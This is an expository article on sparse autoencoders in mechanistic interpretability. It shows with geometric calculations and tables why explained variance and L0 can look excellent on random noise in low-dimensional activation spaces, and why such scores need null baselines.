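# Why sparse codes come cheaply in activation spaces of a few dimensions

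## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few parts from a long list learned in training, so that people can study the parts one at a time. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Recently, researchers have used SAEs mostly on language models.

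A trained SAE is usually scored on how few parts it uses per input and how much of the original activity their sum recovers. In a space of two, three or eight dimensions, both scores can look excellent for almost any data, including random noise, because a modest number of evenly spread directions is enough to put every point near at least one of them.

### Activations, latents and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. If the list has d numbers, the activation is a point in d-dimensional space. A layer with two units gives points on a plane. Language models work in much larger spaces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

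An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into m numbers, the latents:

z = σ(Wx + b)

Each of the m rows of the matrix W takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and the bias b shifts the result. This gives one "pre-activation" per latent, and the function σ then sets most of them to zero. The decoder builds an approximation x̂ from whatever remains:

x̂ = c + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ

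Here c is a fixed offset and each u is a vector of length one, the direction of its latent. A latent with value 5 adds five units of its direction to the sum, and a latent at zero adds nothing. The m directions form the dictionary. In nearly all SAEs the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning m exceeds d. The Gemma dictionaries just mentioned have 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension.

Latents are zero or positive, so each can move the reconstruction forwards along its direction but not backwards. An SAE therefore needs two latents with opposite directions to cover both ends of a line.

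### Three ways to keep most latents at zero

An SAE with more latents than coordinates could simply copy its input, so training has to encourage sparsity. The three common ways of doing this are easiest to compare on one invented example. Take the activation x = (3, 1, 4) and a dictionary of five directions, made up of the coordinate axes u₁, u₂ and u₃ plus u₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and u₅ = (0, 0.6, −0.8). Suppose the encoder has no bias and measures how far x extends along each direction. The pre-activations are then 3, 1, 4, 5 and −2.6.

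The oldest of the three designs, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, both used, takes the ReLU for σ. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. On the example it silences only the fifth latent, and the other four overshoot, giving (6, 1, 8), because u₄ points partly the same way as u₁ and u₃. What makes the code sparse is the training loss, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared error:

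loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Two codes rebuild the example exactly. One uses the three axes with values 3, 1 and 4, which sum to 8; the other uses u₄ at 5 and u₂ at 1, which sum to 6. The penalty favours the second, and the second has fewer active latents. (The directions must have a fixed length for this to work. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every latent, lengthen every direction to compensate, and escape the penalty with the same code.)

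The L1 penalty causes an effect called shrinkage. It penalizes the size of a latent as well as its use, so training pushes the values below what the best reconstruction needs. The ReLU can also make values too small. Suppose each latent should stay off until its pre-activation exceeds 4, because weaker values come from overlap with other directions. With a ReLU, this requires a bias of −4, which also subtracts 4 from every value that stays on. The fourth latent drops from 5 to 1, and the reconstruction shrinks to (0.6, 0, 0.8).

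In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) separated the decision to switch a latent on from the value it then takes. Their JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets pre-activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 4, the fourth latent keeps its full value of 5. The loss now adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, whatever its value. A tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the number of active latents on a given input, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the missing gradient from the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

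TopK drops the penalty, so the loss is squared error alone. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, which lets the designer choose the number of active latents in advance. With k = 1, the example keeps the fourth latent and returns (3, 0, 4). In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Their code also applies a ReLU to the values TopK keeps, to rule out negative ones, though they found that this made no visible difference to training.

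### L0 and explained variance

L0 is the number of latents above zero, averaged over inputs:

L0 = mean over inputs of (number of j with zⱼ > 0)

Explained variance compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error of the laziest possible guess, which is to predict the mean activation x̄ every time:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean activation for every input scores 0. Some papers instead report one minus this score, which they call "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalised error".

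Suppose the mean activation is at the origin. The squared distance of the activation (3, 1, 4) from the mean is then 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. The TopK code with k = 1 has an L0 of 1. Its reconstruction is wrong only in the second coordinate, by 1, so its score is 1 − 1/26, about 0.96. The code with u₄ and u₂ has an L0 of 2 and a score of 1. The shrunken ReLU code also has an L0 of 1, but its squared error is 17, so its score is about 0.35. Over a whole dataset, the formula averages the squared errors and the squared distances separately before dividing, so activations far from the mean count for more than those near it.

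The principal components of a set of activations are perpendicular directions. The first has the largest share of the variance, the second has the largest share of what remains, and so on up to the d-th. Explained variance pools the errors along all of them, so a component with a large share can dominate the score, while one with a tiny share hardly affects it.

Sparsity and explained variance trade off, since an SAE with more active latents can usually reconstruct more. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of the same size at different sparsity levels, plot explained variance or a related measure against L0, and judge a method better if its curve lies higher. Gao and colleagues argued on this basis for TopK over ReLU, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that JumpReLU is equal to TopK or slightly better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more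 than 200 SAEs, observe that this trade-off has dominated the development of new designs. Researchers do much the same outside language models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure of reconstruction and reports 0.9978 on held-out images for an SAE with 8,192 latents.

L0 means little without d, the dimension of the space. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of active latents, approaches d. This is because any d linearly independent directions can reconstruct every vector exactly if their coefficients may take either sign. The Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues use between 80 and 320 latents per input in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so k is far below d. In a plane, k equals d with only two active latents.

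### From a good score to a claim about features

Researchers train an SAE for the directions it learns, not for the reconstruction, since they already have the original activation. Cunningham and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that if one can find directions such that every activation is a sparse combination of them, those directions may be the features that the network uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes the aim in nearly the same terms and names explained variance as one of the field's two primary measures. The other is how much removing a single latent damages the model.

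There was good reason to expect the inference to work. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent features, or properties of their input, as directions in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. But if each feature is rare, few occur together, so their directions can overlap without much confusion and the network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called this superposition and produced it in small networks trained on synthetic data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It represented only the two most important when the features were common, but represented others as well when they were rare. Features are plausibly rare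 in real data too. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, notes that a dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. If the hypothesis holds for a given network, its activations have short descriptions in terms of its own features, and a method that searches for short descriptions might well find these.

Inferring from a good score that an SAE has found the true features requires a further assumption. Korznikov and colleagues state it explicitly: with only a few latents active, directions that missed the true features should give visibly bad reconstructions. Whether they do depends on how far the wrong directions lie from the activations being reconstructed, and therefore on the number of directions and the size of the space. Gao and colleagues remark in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could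 reconstruct perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure. Karvonen and colleagues give the same example and call the sparsity-reconstruction curve necessary but not sufficient. The example does not show how many latents an SAE needs before it starts to behave this way, but when d is small, it needs very few.

The assumption can also fail in a space of moderate size, even when the features are known to exist. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them present at a time, and trained SAEs of four designs with the matching number of latents and the matching L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). When all features were equally common, three of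 the designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. It recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7 and 9%. SAEs with similar explained variance and the same L0 can therefore differ greatly in how many features they recover. These results have limits, since 71% is a middling score and independent random directions may be a poor stand-in for whatever a language model learns. TopK's near-perfect result also shows that an SAE can sometimes recover almost all the features.

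Neither formula measures what the network does next with the activations. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their SAE was trained only on activations, so its directions could reflect patterns in the data that play no part in the network's computation. They separately tested how removing individual latents changed the model's predictions. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, so they used a mixture of reading examples by hand, counting how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that a wide dictionary supplies candidate directions, and that it takes further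 evidence to show that any of them belongs to the network.

### Why a score needs a null model

Whether an explained variance of 0.95 is high depends on what the same procedure would score on data with no structure to find. The same problem arises in ordinary regression, where a model with as many independent predictors as data points fits any data perfectly, even random numbers, so a perfect fit reflects only the number of predictors.

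The missing comparison is with a null model, a copy of the experiment that removes the structure of interest and keeps everything else the same, including the dimension of the space, the number of latents and the sparsity level. One can remove the structure from the data, for instance by replacing the activations with noise, from the network by leaving it untrained, or from the dictionary by choosing its directions at random. If the real activations score 0.95 and the null scores 0.40, something in the activations suits a sparse code and is worth investigating. If the null scores 0.94, the 0.95 is very weak evidence for features.

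The choice of null matters because each one removes something different. Shi and colleagues observe that the interpretation of such controls depends on which part the experimenter has randomised and which part can still learn. Each score also needs its own null. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions and principal components, but only on interpretability, meaning how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active. L0 and explained variance need a baseline that shows how well an autoencoder can score on them when there are no features to find. In a small space, much of that baseline can be calculated by hand.

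## Points in a plane coded by evenly spaced directions

The baseline for a plane can be calculated with a few lines of trigonometry. Suppose a layer has two units and its activations are isotropic noise, scattered around the origin with no preferred direction. Such data contain no features. The code has m directions, spaced at equal angles around a circle. Each input activates one latent, the one whose direction makes the smallest angle with the activation. The latent's value is how far the activation extends along that direction.

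A TopK SAE with k = 1 can follow this rule exactly. If the rows of its encoder equal the directions and its bias is zero, each pre-activation is the activation's length times the cosine of the angle, so the nearest direction always has the largest one. The rule itself comes from data compression. *Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection* (2016) describes it as gain-shape vector quantisation, which stores a vector's length separately and picks its orientation from a fixed list. (That version allows negative coefficients, so each direction there does the work of two latents.)

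### One active latent

Neighbouring directions are 2π/m apart, so every point is within an angle of π/m of the nearest one. If a point is at distance r from the origin and at an angle θ to its nearest direction, its reconstruction is the foot of the perpendicular from the point to that direction. The reconstruction has length r cos θ and misses the point by r sin θ, so the squared error is r² sin² θ. Since the mean is at the origin, the variance is the average of r².

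In isotropic data the angle is independent of the distance, and θ is equally likely to take any value between −π/m and π/m. The average of r² sin² θ is then the average of r² times the average of sin² θ. Dividing by the variance leaves only the second:

unexplained fraction = mean of sin² θ = ½[1 − mean of cos 2θ] = ½[1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m)]

When m is large, sin x / x is close to 1 − x²/6, so the fraction is about π²/(3m²). Doubling the number of directions therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

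| Directions (m) | Largest angle to the nearest | Explained variance: even spacing, isotropic data | Even spacing, least favourable data | Random directions, isotropic data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 81.8% | 50.0% | 64% |
| 8 | 22.5° | 95.0% | 85.4% | 83% |
| 16 | 11.25° | 98.7% | 96.2% | 94% |
| 32 | 5.6° | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98% |

All of these percentages are calculated from the geometry, not taken from published measurements, and assume an L0 of 1. The first principal component explains 50% of the variance in isotropic data in a plane, because the variance splits equally between any two perpendicular directions. The formula gives the same 50% at m = 2, where two opposite latents cover a single line. Going from two latents to eight raises the score to 95% while L0 stays at 1.

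Training can produce arrangements of this kind. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents dividing up a circle.

### Why distance drops out

The formula contains m but not r, so it gives the same score for a Gaussian cloud, a filled disc, a thin ring or a cloud with a few extremely distant points, as long as direction and distance are independent. A latent's value can be any positive number, so a distant point needs no more latents than a near one. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) observes the same about sparse coding in general, where only the shape of a signal has to come from a fixed list and its size is free.

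This holds for TopK, which compares latents with each other. A JumpReLU latent compares its pre-activation with a fixed threshold, so a point far from the origin may switch on several latents and a point near it may switch on none. The two kinds of rule also divide a space differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines the region where Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, represents the days of the week. TopK latents split this region by angle, while the latents of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty split it along straight boundaries.

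### Turning the dictionary

Isotropic data are distributed the same way in every direction, so rotating the whole dictionary leaves the score unchanged. Sixteen directions starting at 0° and sixteen starting at 7° have the same L0 and the same explained variance, but have no direction in common. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point could return either set, so a researcher who took the directions for features could get a different list from each run.

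Bhalla and colleagues suggest that something similar explains a familiar complaint about SAEs, that retraining one on the same activations gives different latents. They use "tiling" to describe latents specialising in different regions of a continuous shape, and they point out that many tilings can represent the same shape equally well. On this view, the individual directions are partly arbitrary, so latents can differ between runs even when training succeeds.

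The same argument extends to data that are not isotropic. Take any set of points in the plane with its mean at the origin (the decoder's offset can supply the mean) and average the score over every possible rotation of the dictionary. As the dictionary turns, the angle between a given point and its nearest direction takes each value from −π/m to π/m equally often. The average score therefore equals the score for isotropic data, and at least one rotation must do as well or better. For any data in a plane, some dictionary of eight directions explains at least 95% of the variance with one active latent, and some dictionary of 16 explains at least 98.7%.

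However the directions are rotated, the unexplained fraction is at most sin²(π/m), which is reached when every point lies halfway between two directions. With 16 directions, that is 3.8%. An explained variance of 0.96 from a 16-latent SAE on a two-unit layer is therefore no evidence of anything about the layer.

### Random directions

Even spacing is best for isotropic data because the error inside a gap between neighbouring directions grows roughly with the cube of the gap's width. A wide gap therefore adds more error than narrower gaps elsewhere remove. But directions chosen at random, without looking at any data, are not much worse.

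The chance that a single random direction misses a given point by more than an angle t is 1 − t/π, so the chance that all m of them do is (1 − t/π)^m. Averaging the error over this distribution, and counting a point as wholly unexplained if every direction is more than 90° away, gives

expected unexplained fraction = ∫ sin(2t) (1 − t/π)^m dt, for t from 0 to π/2

For 16 random directions the expected error is 5.8%, so they explain about 94% on average. When m is large, the expected error approaches 2π²/m², six times the error of even spacing, so it takes about two and a half times as many random directions to reach the same score. In a plane that is still only a few extra directions, so an SAE can score well there even if its training did little to place its directions.

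### Two active latents

With two active latents the error can vanish altogether. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions. If these are less than 180° apart, as they already are when m = 3, some positive amount of each adds up to the point. For a gap g between the two directions, and a point at distance r and angle φ from the first, the amounts are

r sin(g − φ) / sin g  and  r sin φ / sin g

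Steps along three or more evenly spaced directions can add up to any point in the plane. For example, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, a point one unit from the origin at 60° is the sum of one unit along each of the first two.

An SAE's encoder may not be able to calculate these amounts, however, because the correct formula for a latent generally changes as the point moves from one side of its direction to the other, and a single weighted sum cannot match both formulas. Four directions at right angles avoid this problem. A plain ReLU encoder with no bias then has one latent each for right, left, up and down. At most two are active at a time and the reconstruction is perfect, so this SAE has an L0 of 2 and an explained variance of 1, but it only copies the two coordinates, with a separate latent for each sign.

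### Data that really do lie on rays

Planar activations can still contain directions worth finding. In the five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues, the feature directions formed a pentagon when each feature was absent 90% of the time. If the features occur independently at that rate, about 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the activation for each of those inputs lies on one of five rays from the origin. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which reuses this toy model, notes that the directions form regular polygons for certain sizes of network.

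In the idealised case where every point lies on one of five evenly spaced rays, with the same spread of distances on each, a dictionary of those five directions explains 100% of the variance at an L0 of 1. The same dictionary explains 87.8% on isotropic data, and the difference of 12 percentage points is evidence of structure. The effect of rotation is also evidence. Turning the five directions by 36°, so that each falls midway between two rays, lowers the score on the five-ray data from 100% to 65% but does not change the score on isotropic data.

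With 32 latents, an SAE dictionary that contains the five rays and spreads its other 27 directions as evenly as possible still scores 100% on the five-ray data, but it now scores 99.7% on isotropic data. The difference has fallen from 12 points to 0.3, and each further doubling of m cuts it to about a quarter. Imperfect training could easily hide a difference that small.

A high score is also much weaker evidence that the larger dictionary has found the right directions. Thirty-two evenly spaced directions cannot include all five rays, since 32 is not a multiple of five. If one direction lines up with a ray, the other four rays are each 2 to 5 degrees from the nearest direction. Yet this dictionary explains 99.7% of the five-ray data, and about as much when turned to any other angle. A researcher could therefore reconstruct activations with five true features almost perfectly, with an L0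 of 1, and still have at most one of the five directions exactly right.

Small dictionaries are the better test here because real structure and noise get clearly different scores with five latents. In a dictionary of 32, the extra latents reconstruct the noise almost as well as the structure.

### Sparse compared with what

Researchers sometimes measure sparsity as L0/m, the fraction of latents that are active. In the plane with one active latent per point, this fraction is 25% for four directions, 6% for 16 and 3% for 32. By this measure the code becomes sparser as the dictionary grows, but only because the number of inactive latents increases. L0/d, the number of active latents divided by the dimension of the space, remains one half.

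The fraction of active latents is especially misleading when a wide SAE is trained on a space with few dimensions. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) includes SAEs with 400 hidden units trained on a four-dimensional representation of simulated data, and plots the fraction of active neurons against the number of hidden units. If one of these SAEs used four latents on every input, only 1% of its units would be active, even though its code would use as many numbers as the original representation.

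L0/d also helps identify when a large model is in a similar position. When k is a large fraction of d, an SAE can do well by learning the k directions of greatest variance and using them on most inputs. In the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activations, such frequently active latents began to appear at around k = 256 and were common at k = 512. Those values are one third and two thirds of the dimension, and one active latent in a plane falls between them, at one half of the dimension.

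Another way to see what the extra latents cost is to count bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. The sender must transmit the value of each active latent and also which latent it is, so the message for one activation needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

where B is the number of bits per value. Each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent. With B = 7, the figure they use for GPT-2, a point in a plane costs 11 bits with 16 directions and 14 bits with 128. Sending the two coordinates at the same seven bits each also costs 14. By this measure a wide dictionary on a plane saves little or nothing, however small L0/m becomes. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits, against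 5,376 for the original activation. They acknowledge that the comparison flatters the SAE, which recovers only 93% of the variance, but a nearly fourfold saving is far more than any planar code can offer at a similar precision.

### Naming the slices

An example from an online discussion among interpretability researchers suggests that meaningless directions can be hard to recognise, because people can still say what they seem to stand for. In the example, an image-processing network has reduced its input to two variables, "tree", which measures how tree-like something is, and "size". Its activations lie in a plane with these two axes. An SAE trained on them might have a latent for "fir" (high tree, high size), one for "house" (low tree, high size) and one for "bush" (middling tree, low size). A larger dictionary might divide "bush" into checkerberry and honeyberry bushes, which differ in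 size.

If both variables are measured from their averages, these labels correspond to directions in the plane. "Fir" points up and to the right, "house" up and to the left, and "bush" straight down. The later layers of this imagined network use only "tree" and "size", and the number of named slices depends on how many latents the researcher chose. The labels are still accurate, since firs do activate the "fir" latent. A person reading the examples that activate each latent would find them coherent and might therefore conclude that the network has a concept of a fir.

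Slices score better than axes. Coding the plane by its two axes takes two active latents for most points, while 32 slices take one and lose only 0.3% of the variance if the data are isotropic. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same argument with separate categories instead of a continuous plane. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because that gives an L0 of 1, whereas separate latents for colour and shape give an L0 of 2. The activations alone are not enough to determine which description the network uses.

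A commenter on the post doubted that this matters much, since a researcher can still learn from a "red square" latent that the network represents red things and square things. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to list the information in a layer, but less so if the aim is to follow the computation. A network that adjusts "size" does so for firs, houses and bushes alike, and a dictionary of slices splits that one operation across many latents.

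A stronger objection, made in a reply to the tree example, is that a language model handles many tasks but only a few at a time, and all of their variables compete for the same dictionary. An SAE that used 32 latents for each pair of variables might run out, and could then do better by giving each variable its own latent. According to the reply, an SAE still goes wrong in the way described when it has a large dictionary and only one small set of variables to represent, as a wide SAE on a two-unit layer does.

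## Three or more dimensions: how many directions are needed

With one active latent, eight evenly spaced directions in a plane explain 95% of the variance of isotropic noise. In three dimensions, reaching 95% takes about 40 directions. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, no dictionary that a computer could store comes close to 95%.

Most numbers of directions have no perfectly even arrangement on a sphere, so the planar formula does not carry over directly. But a limit that no arrangement can beat is almost as easy to calculate.

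### Equal caps set the limit

For isotropic noise in d dimensions and a code with one active latent, the unexplained fraction at a point doesn't depend on the point's distance from the origin, just as in the plane. It is therefore enough to consider points at distance one. A point at an angle θ to its nearest direction has an unexplained fraction of sin² θ.

Each direction represents the region of the sphere that is closer to it than to any other direction. For a given area, the error is smallest if the region is a round cap centred on the direction, since any other shape replaces nearer points with farther ones. Equal caps also keep the total error down, because enlarging one cap and shrinking another by the same area adds points that are farther from their direction than the removed points were from theirs. No m directions can therefore score better than m equal caps, each covering 1/m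 of the sphere.

In three dimensions, a cap that extends to an angle α covers a fraction (1 − cos α)/2 of the sphere. Setting this equal to 1/m gives cos α = 1 − 2/m, which can be written as a. The area of a cap is proportional to its height, so the values of cos θ within it are spread evenly between a and 1, and the average of cos² θ is (1 + a + a²)/3. Hence

unexplained fraction ≥ 1 − (1 + a + a²)/3, with a = 1 − 2/m

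With 64 directions, a is 0.969 and the code can explain at most 96.9% of the variance. The limit is 90.3% with 20 directions and 89.8% with 19, so explaining 90% of the variance takes at least 20.

Apart from two hemispheres, equal round caps cannot cover a sphere without gaps or overlaps, so real dictionaries fall slightly short of the limit. Six latents, one in each direction along the three axes, explain 70.1% of isotropic noise, against a limit of 70.4%. Many well-spread directions divide the sphere into regions that are mostly close to regular hexagons, and the error is then less than 1% above the minimum set by the limit. In the plane, the caps are arcs, which fit together exactly, so evenly spaced directions reach the limit.

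The limit applies only to isotropic data. As with the five rays in the plane, a score above it is evidence that the activations have some structure, but in three dimensions with 64 latents a score can exceed the limit by at most 3.1 percentage points.

### Growth with dimension

The same argument works for any d, with a different formula for the size of a cap. The points at an angle θ to a direction form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, whose size is proportional to sin^(d−2) θ. The angle α at the rim of each cap then satisfies

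∫ sin^(d−2) θ dθ from 0 to α = (1/m) ∫ sin^(d−2) θ dθ from 0 to π

and the limit is

unexplained fraction ≥ ∫ sin^d θ dθ / ∫ sin^(d−2) θ dθ, both from 0 to α

The table gives values calculated from these formulas, not published measurements.

| Dimension (d) | Most that 64 directions can explain | Fewest directions for 90% | Increase in m that halves a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 6 | 1.4 times |
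| 3 | 96.9% | 20 | 2 times |
| 4 | 89.7% | 67 | 2.8 times |
| 8 | 61% | about 8,600 | 11 times |
| 16 | 35% | about 116 million | 181 times |
| 768 | 0.8% | about 10³⁸⁵ | about 10¹¹⁵ times |

The steep growth comes from the size of small caps. A cap of small angle α covers a fraction of the sphere proportional to α^(d−1), so m equal caps have an angle proportional to m^(−1/(d−1)). The unexplained fraction is roughly proportional to the square of the angle:

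unexplained fraction ∝ m^(−2/(d−1))

The exponent is −2 in the plane but −1 in three dimensions, where doubling the dictionary's width only halves the error. In 768 dimensions the exponent is about −0.0026, so making the dictionary ten times as wide lowers the error by about 0.6%.

In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so even the closest of many directions is usually far from a given one. A dictionary of 16 million directions, as many as in the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, could explain only about 4% of the variance of isotropic noise in 768 dimensions with one active latent. A much higher score with so few active latents in such a space would rule out isotropic noise.

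Between these extremes, the result depends on the exact number of dimensions. A 64-latent SAE could score almost 90% on noise from a four-unit layer but no more than 61% on noise from an eight-unit layer. A dictionary of 8,600 latents would be excessive for an eight-unit layer, but many dictionaries used on language models are larger.

### Random directions lose less in higher dimensions

In the plane, a large dictionary of random directions has six times the error of an evenly spaced one. The penalty shrinks as d grows. For large m, the error of random directions divided by the cap limit approaches

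Γ(1 + 2/(d−1)) × (d+1)/(d−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ratio is 6 for d = 2, 2 for d = 3, about 1.5 for d = 4, 1.16 for d = 8 and 1.06 for d = 16.

In three dimensions, the expected fraction of variance left unexplained by m random directions is very close to 4m/((m+1)(m+2)). Sixty-four random directions explain 94.0% on average, against a limit of 96.9%. Reaching 90% takes 37 random directions, compared with 20 at the limit. As in the plane, the average over random dictionaries is the same for any data whose mean is at the origin. Someone who chose 64 random directions without looking at a three-unit layer would therefore expect to explain 94% of its variance with one active latent, whatever the layer computed.

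In *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006) compared random dictionaries with dictionaries whose directions are the most widely separated known. In simulations of Gaussian noise in 4, 6 and 10 dimensions, with one or two active directions, the two kinds differed only slightly in error. Arranging the directions carefully during training can therefore reduce error on isotropic noise only slightly, except when the space is very small.

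### Several active latents

SAEs on language models use tens or hundreds of latents per input, so noise is easier to code than in the single-latent limit. With k active latents, an activation only has to lie near a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k of the m directions, instead of near a single direction, and there are far more of these subspaces than directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limit for this case. They are interested in features that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a ring. The d in their theorem is the dimension of the subspace that holds one such feature, and this can be small even if the full activation space is large. They assume that the feature's points, all at distance t from the origin, fill at least a small patch of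 the sphere within that subspace. They then ask how many directions it takes to bring every one of these points within a distance ε of the span of some k directions. For k below d and small enough ε, the answer is

m ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C is a positive constant that depends on d, k and the size of the patch. Once k reaches d, no such growth occurs, because d perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly.

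The exponent comes from counting subspaces. The points within ε of a k-dimensional subspace fill a fraction of the space proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k), because a point must be close to the subspace in each of the d − k remaining dimensions. Malgouyres and Nikolova (2018) derive this scaling for data spread uniformly through a region in *Average performance of the sparsest approximation using a general dictionary*. Covering all the points therefore takes about (t/ε)^(d−k) subspaces. A dictionary of m directions supplies at most (m choose k) subspaces, which is no more than m^k. So m^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the exponent in the theorem.

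Take d = 4 and suppose that the error must fall to a tenth of its present value:

- With k = 1 the exponent is 3, so the bound on the number of directions rises 1,000 times.
- With k = 2 it is 1, and the bound rises 10 times.
- With k = 3 it is 1/3, and the bound rises about 2.2 times.

With k = 4, four directions are enough for any precision. In the theorem, ε is a distance, so reducing it tenfold cuts the squared error and the unexplained variance a hundredfold. For k = 1, the exponent d − 1 agrees with the cap argument, in which the unexplained fraction scales as m^(−2/(d−1)).

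In a large space, the exponent stays high even when k is fairly large. With d = 768 and k = 32, the exponent is 23, so reducing the distance tenfold multiplies the bound by 10²³. The exponent falls to 1 only when k reaches half of d. The ratio of k to d therefore matters more than k itself, as it did in the plane.

The theorem has two limitations as a guide to SAE scores. Dalili and Mahdavi require every point to be within ε, whereas explained variance averages over points and can forgive a few bad ones. They also give no numerical value for C, so the theorem shows how the required number of directions grows but not what it is. (The number for a given average score has to come from a calculation like the one behind the table, or from the information-theoretic bound below.)

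The result also extends to a feature that shares its activation with others. The bound has the same form, but with ε replaced by ε + η + μst, where η is the largest possible length of the noise, s is the number of features active at once, and μ is the largest overlap between directions from two different features. Suppose that t = 1, five features are active, the largest overlap is 0.01 and there is no noise. The interference term μst is then 0.05, so for a four-dimensional feature and k = 1 the bound never exceeds C × 20³, or 8,000 C, however small ε becomes. Interference can therefore keep the bound from showing that more directions are needed, but it doesn't provide a way to use fewer.

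### Non-negative latents need at least one more direction

Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative coefficients in this theorem. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs more than d directions to reach every point. If d directions are linearly dependent, they do not span the space. If they are independent, each point has only one set of coefficients, and the negative of the directions' sum needs a coefficient of −1 on every direction.

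In d dimensions, d + 1 directions are enough to reach every point exactly with at most d active latents. The directions can run from the centre of a regular simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) to its corners. Any point is a weighted sum of these directions, though some coefficients may be negative. Because the directions add up to zero, subtracting the lowest coefficient from every coefficient doesn't move the point. After the subtraction, no coefficient is negative and at least one is zero, so at most d latents are active.

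A simple encoder generally cannot calculate these coefficients but, as in the plane, it can copy the d coordinates with 2d latents, one for each direction along each axis. For an eight-unit layer, 16 latents give an explained variance of 1 at an L0 of 8 on any data.

The same 2d latents also do surprisingly well when k is smaller than d. A TopK encoder then keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values. For Gaussian noise with large d, the largest half of the coordinates hold about 93% of the variance and the largest tenth hold about 44%. These proportions barely change as d grows further, so adding dimensions doesn't make the noise much harder to reconstruct if L0 rises in proportion to d.

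### A limit from information theory

Fletcher and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average error of any dictionary of a given size when k directions are active. They were studying how to remove noise from signals, and for that they needed to know how well a dictionary represents pure Gaussian noise.

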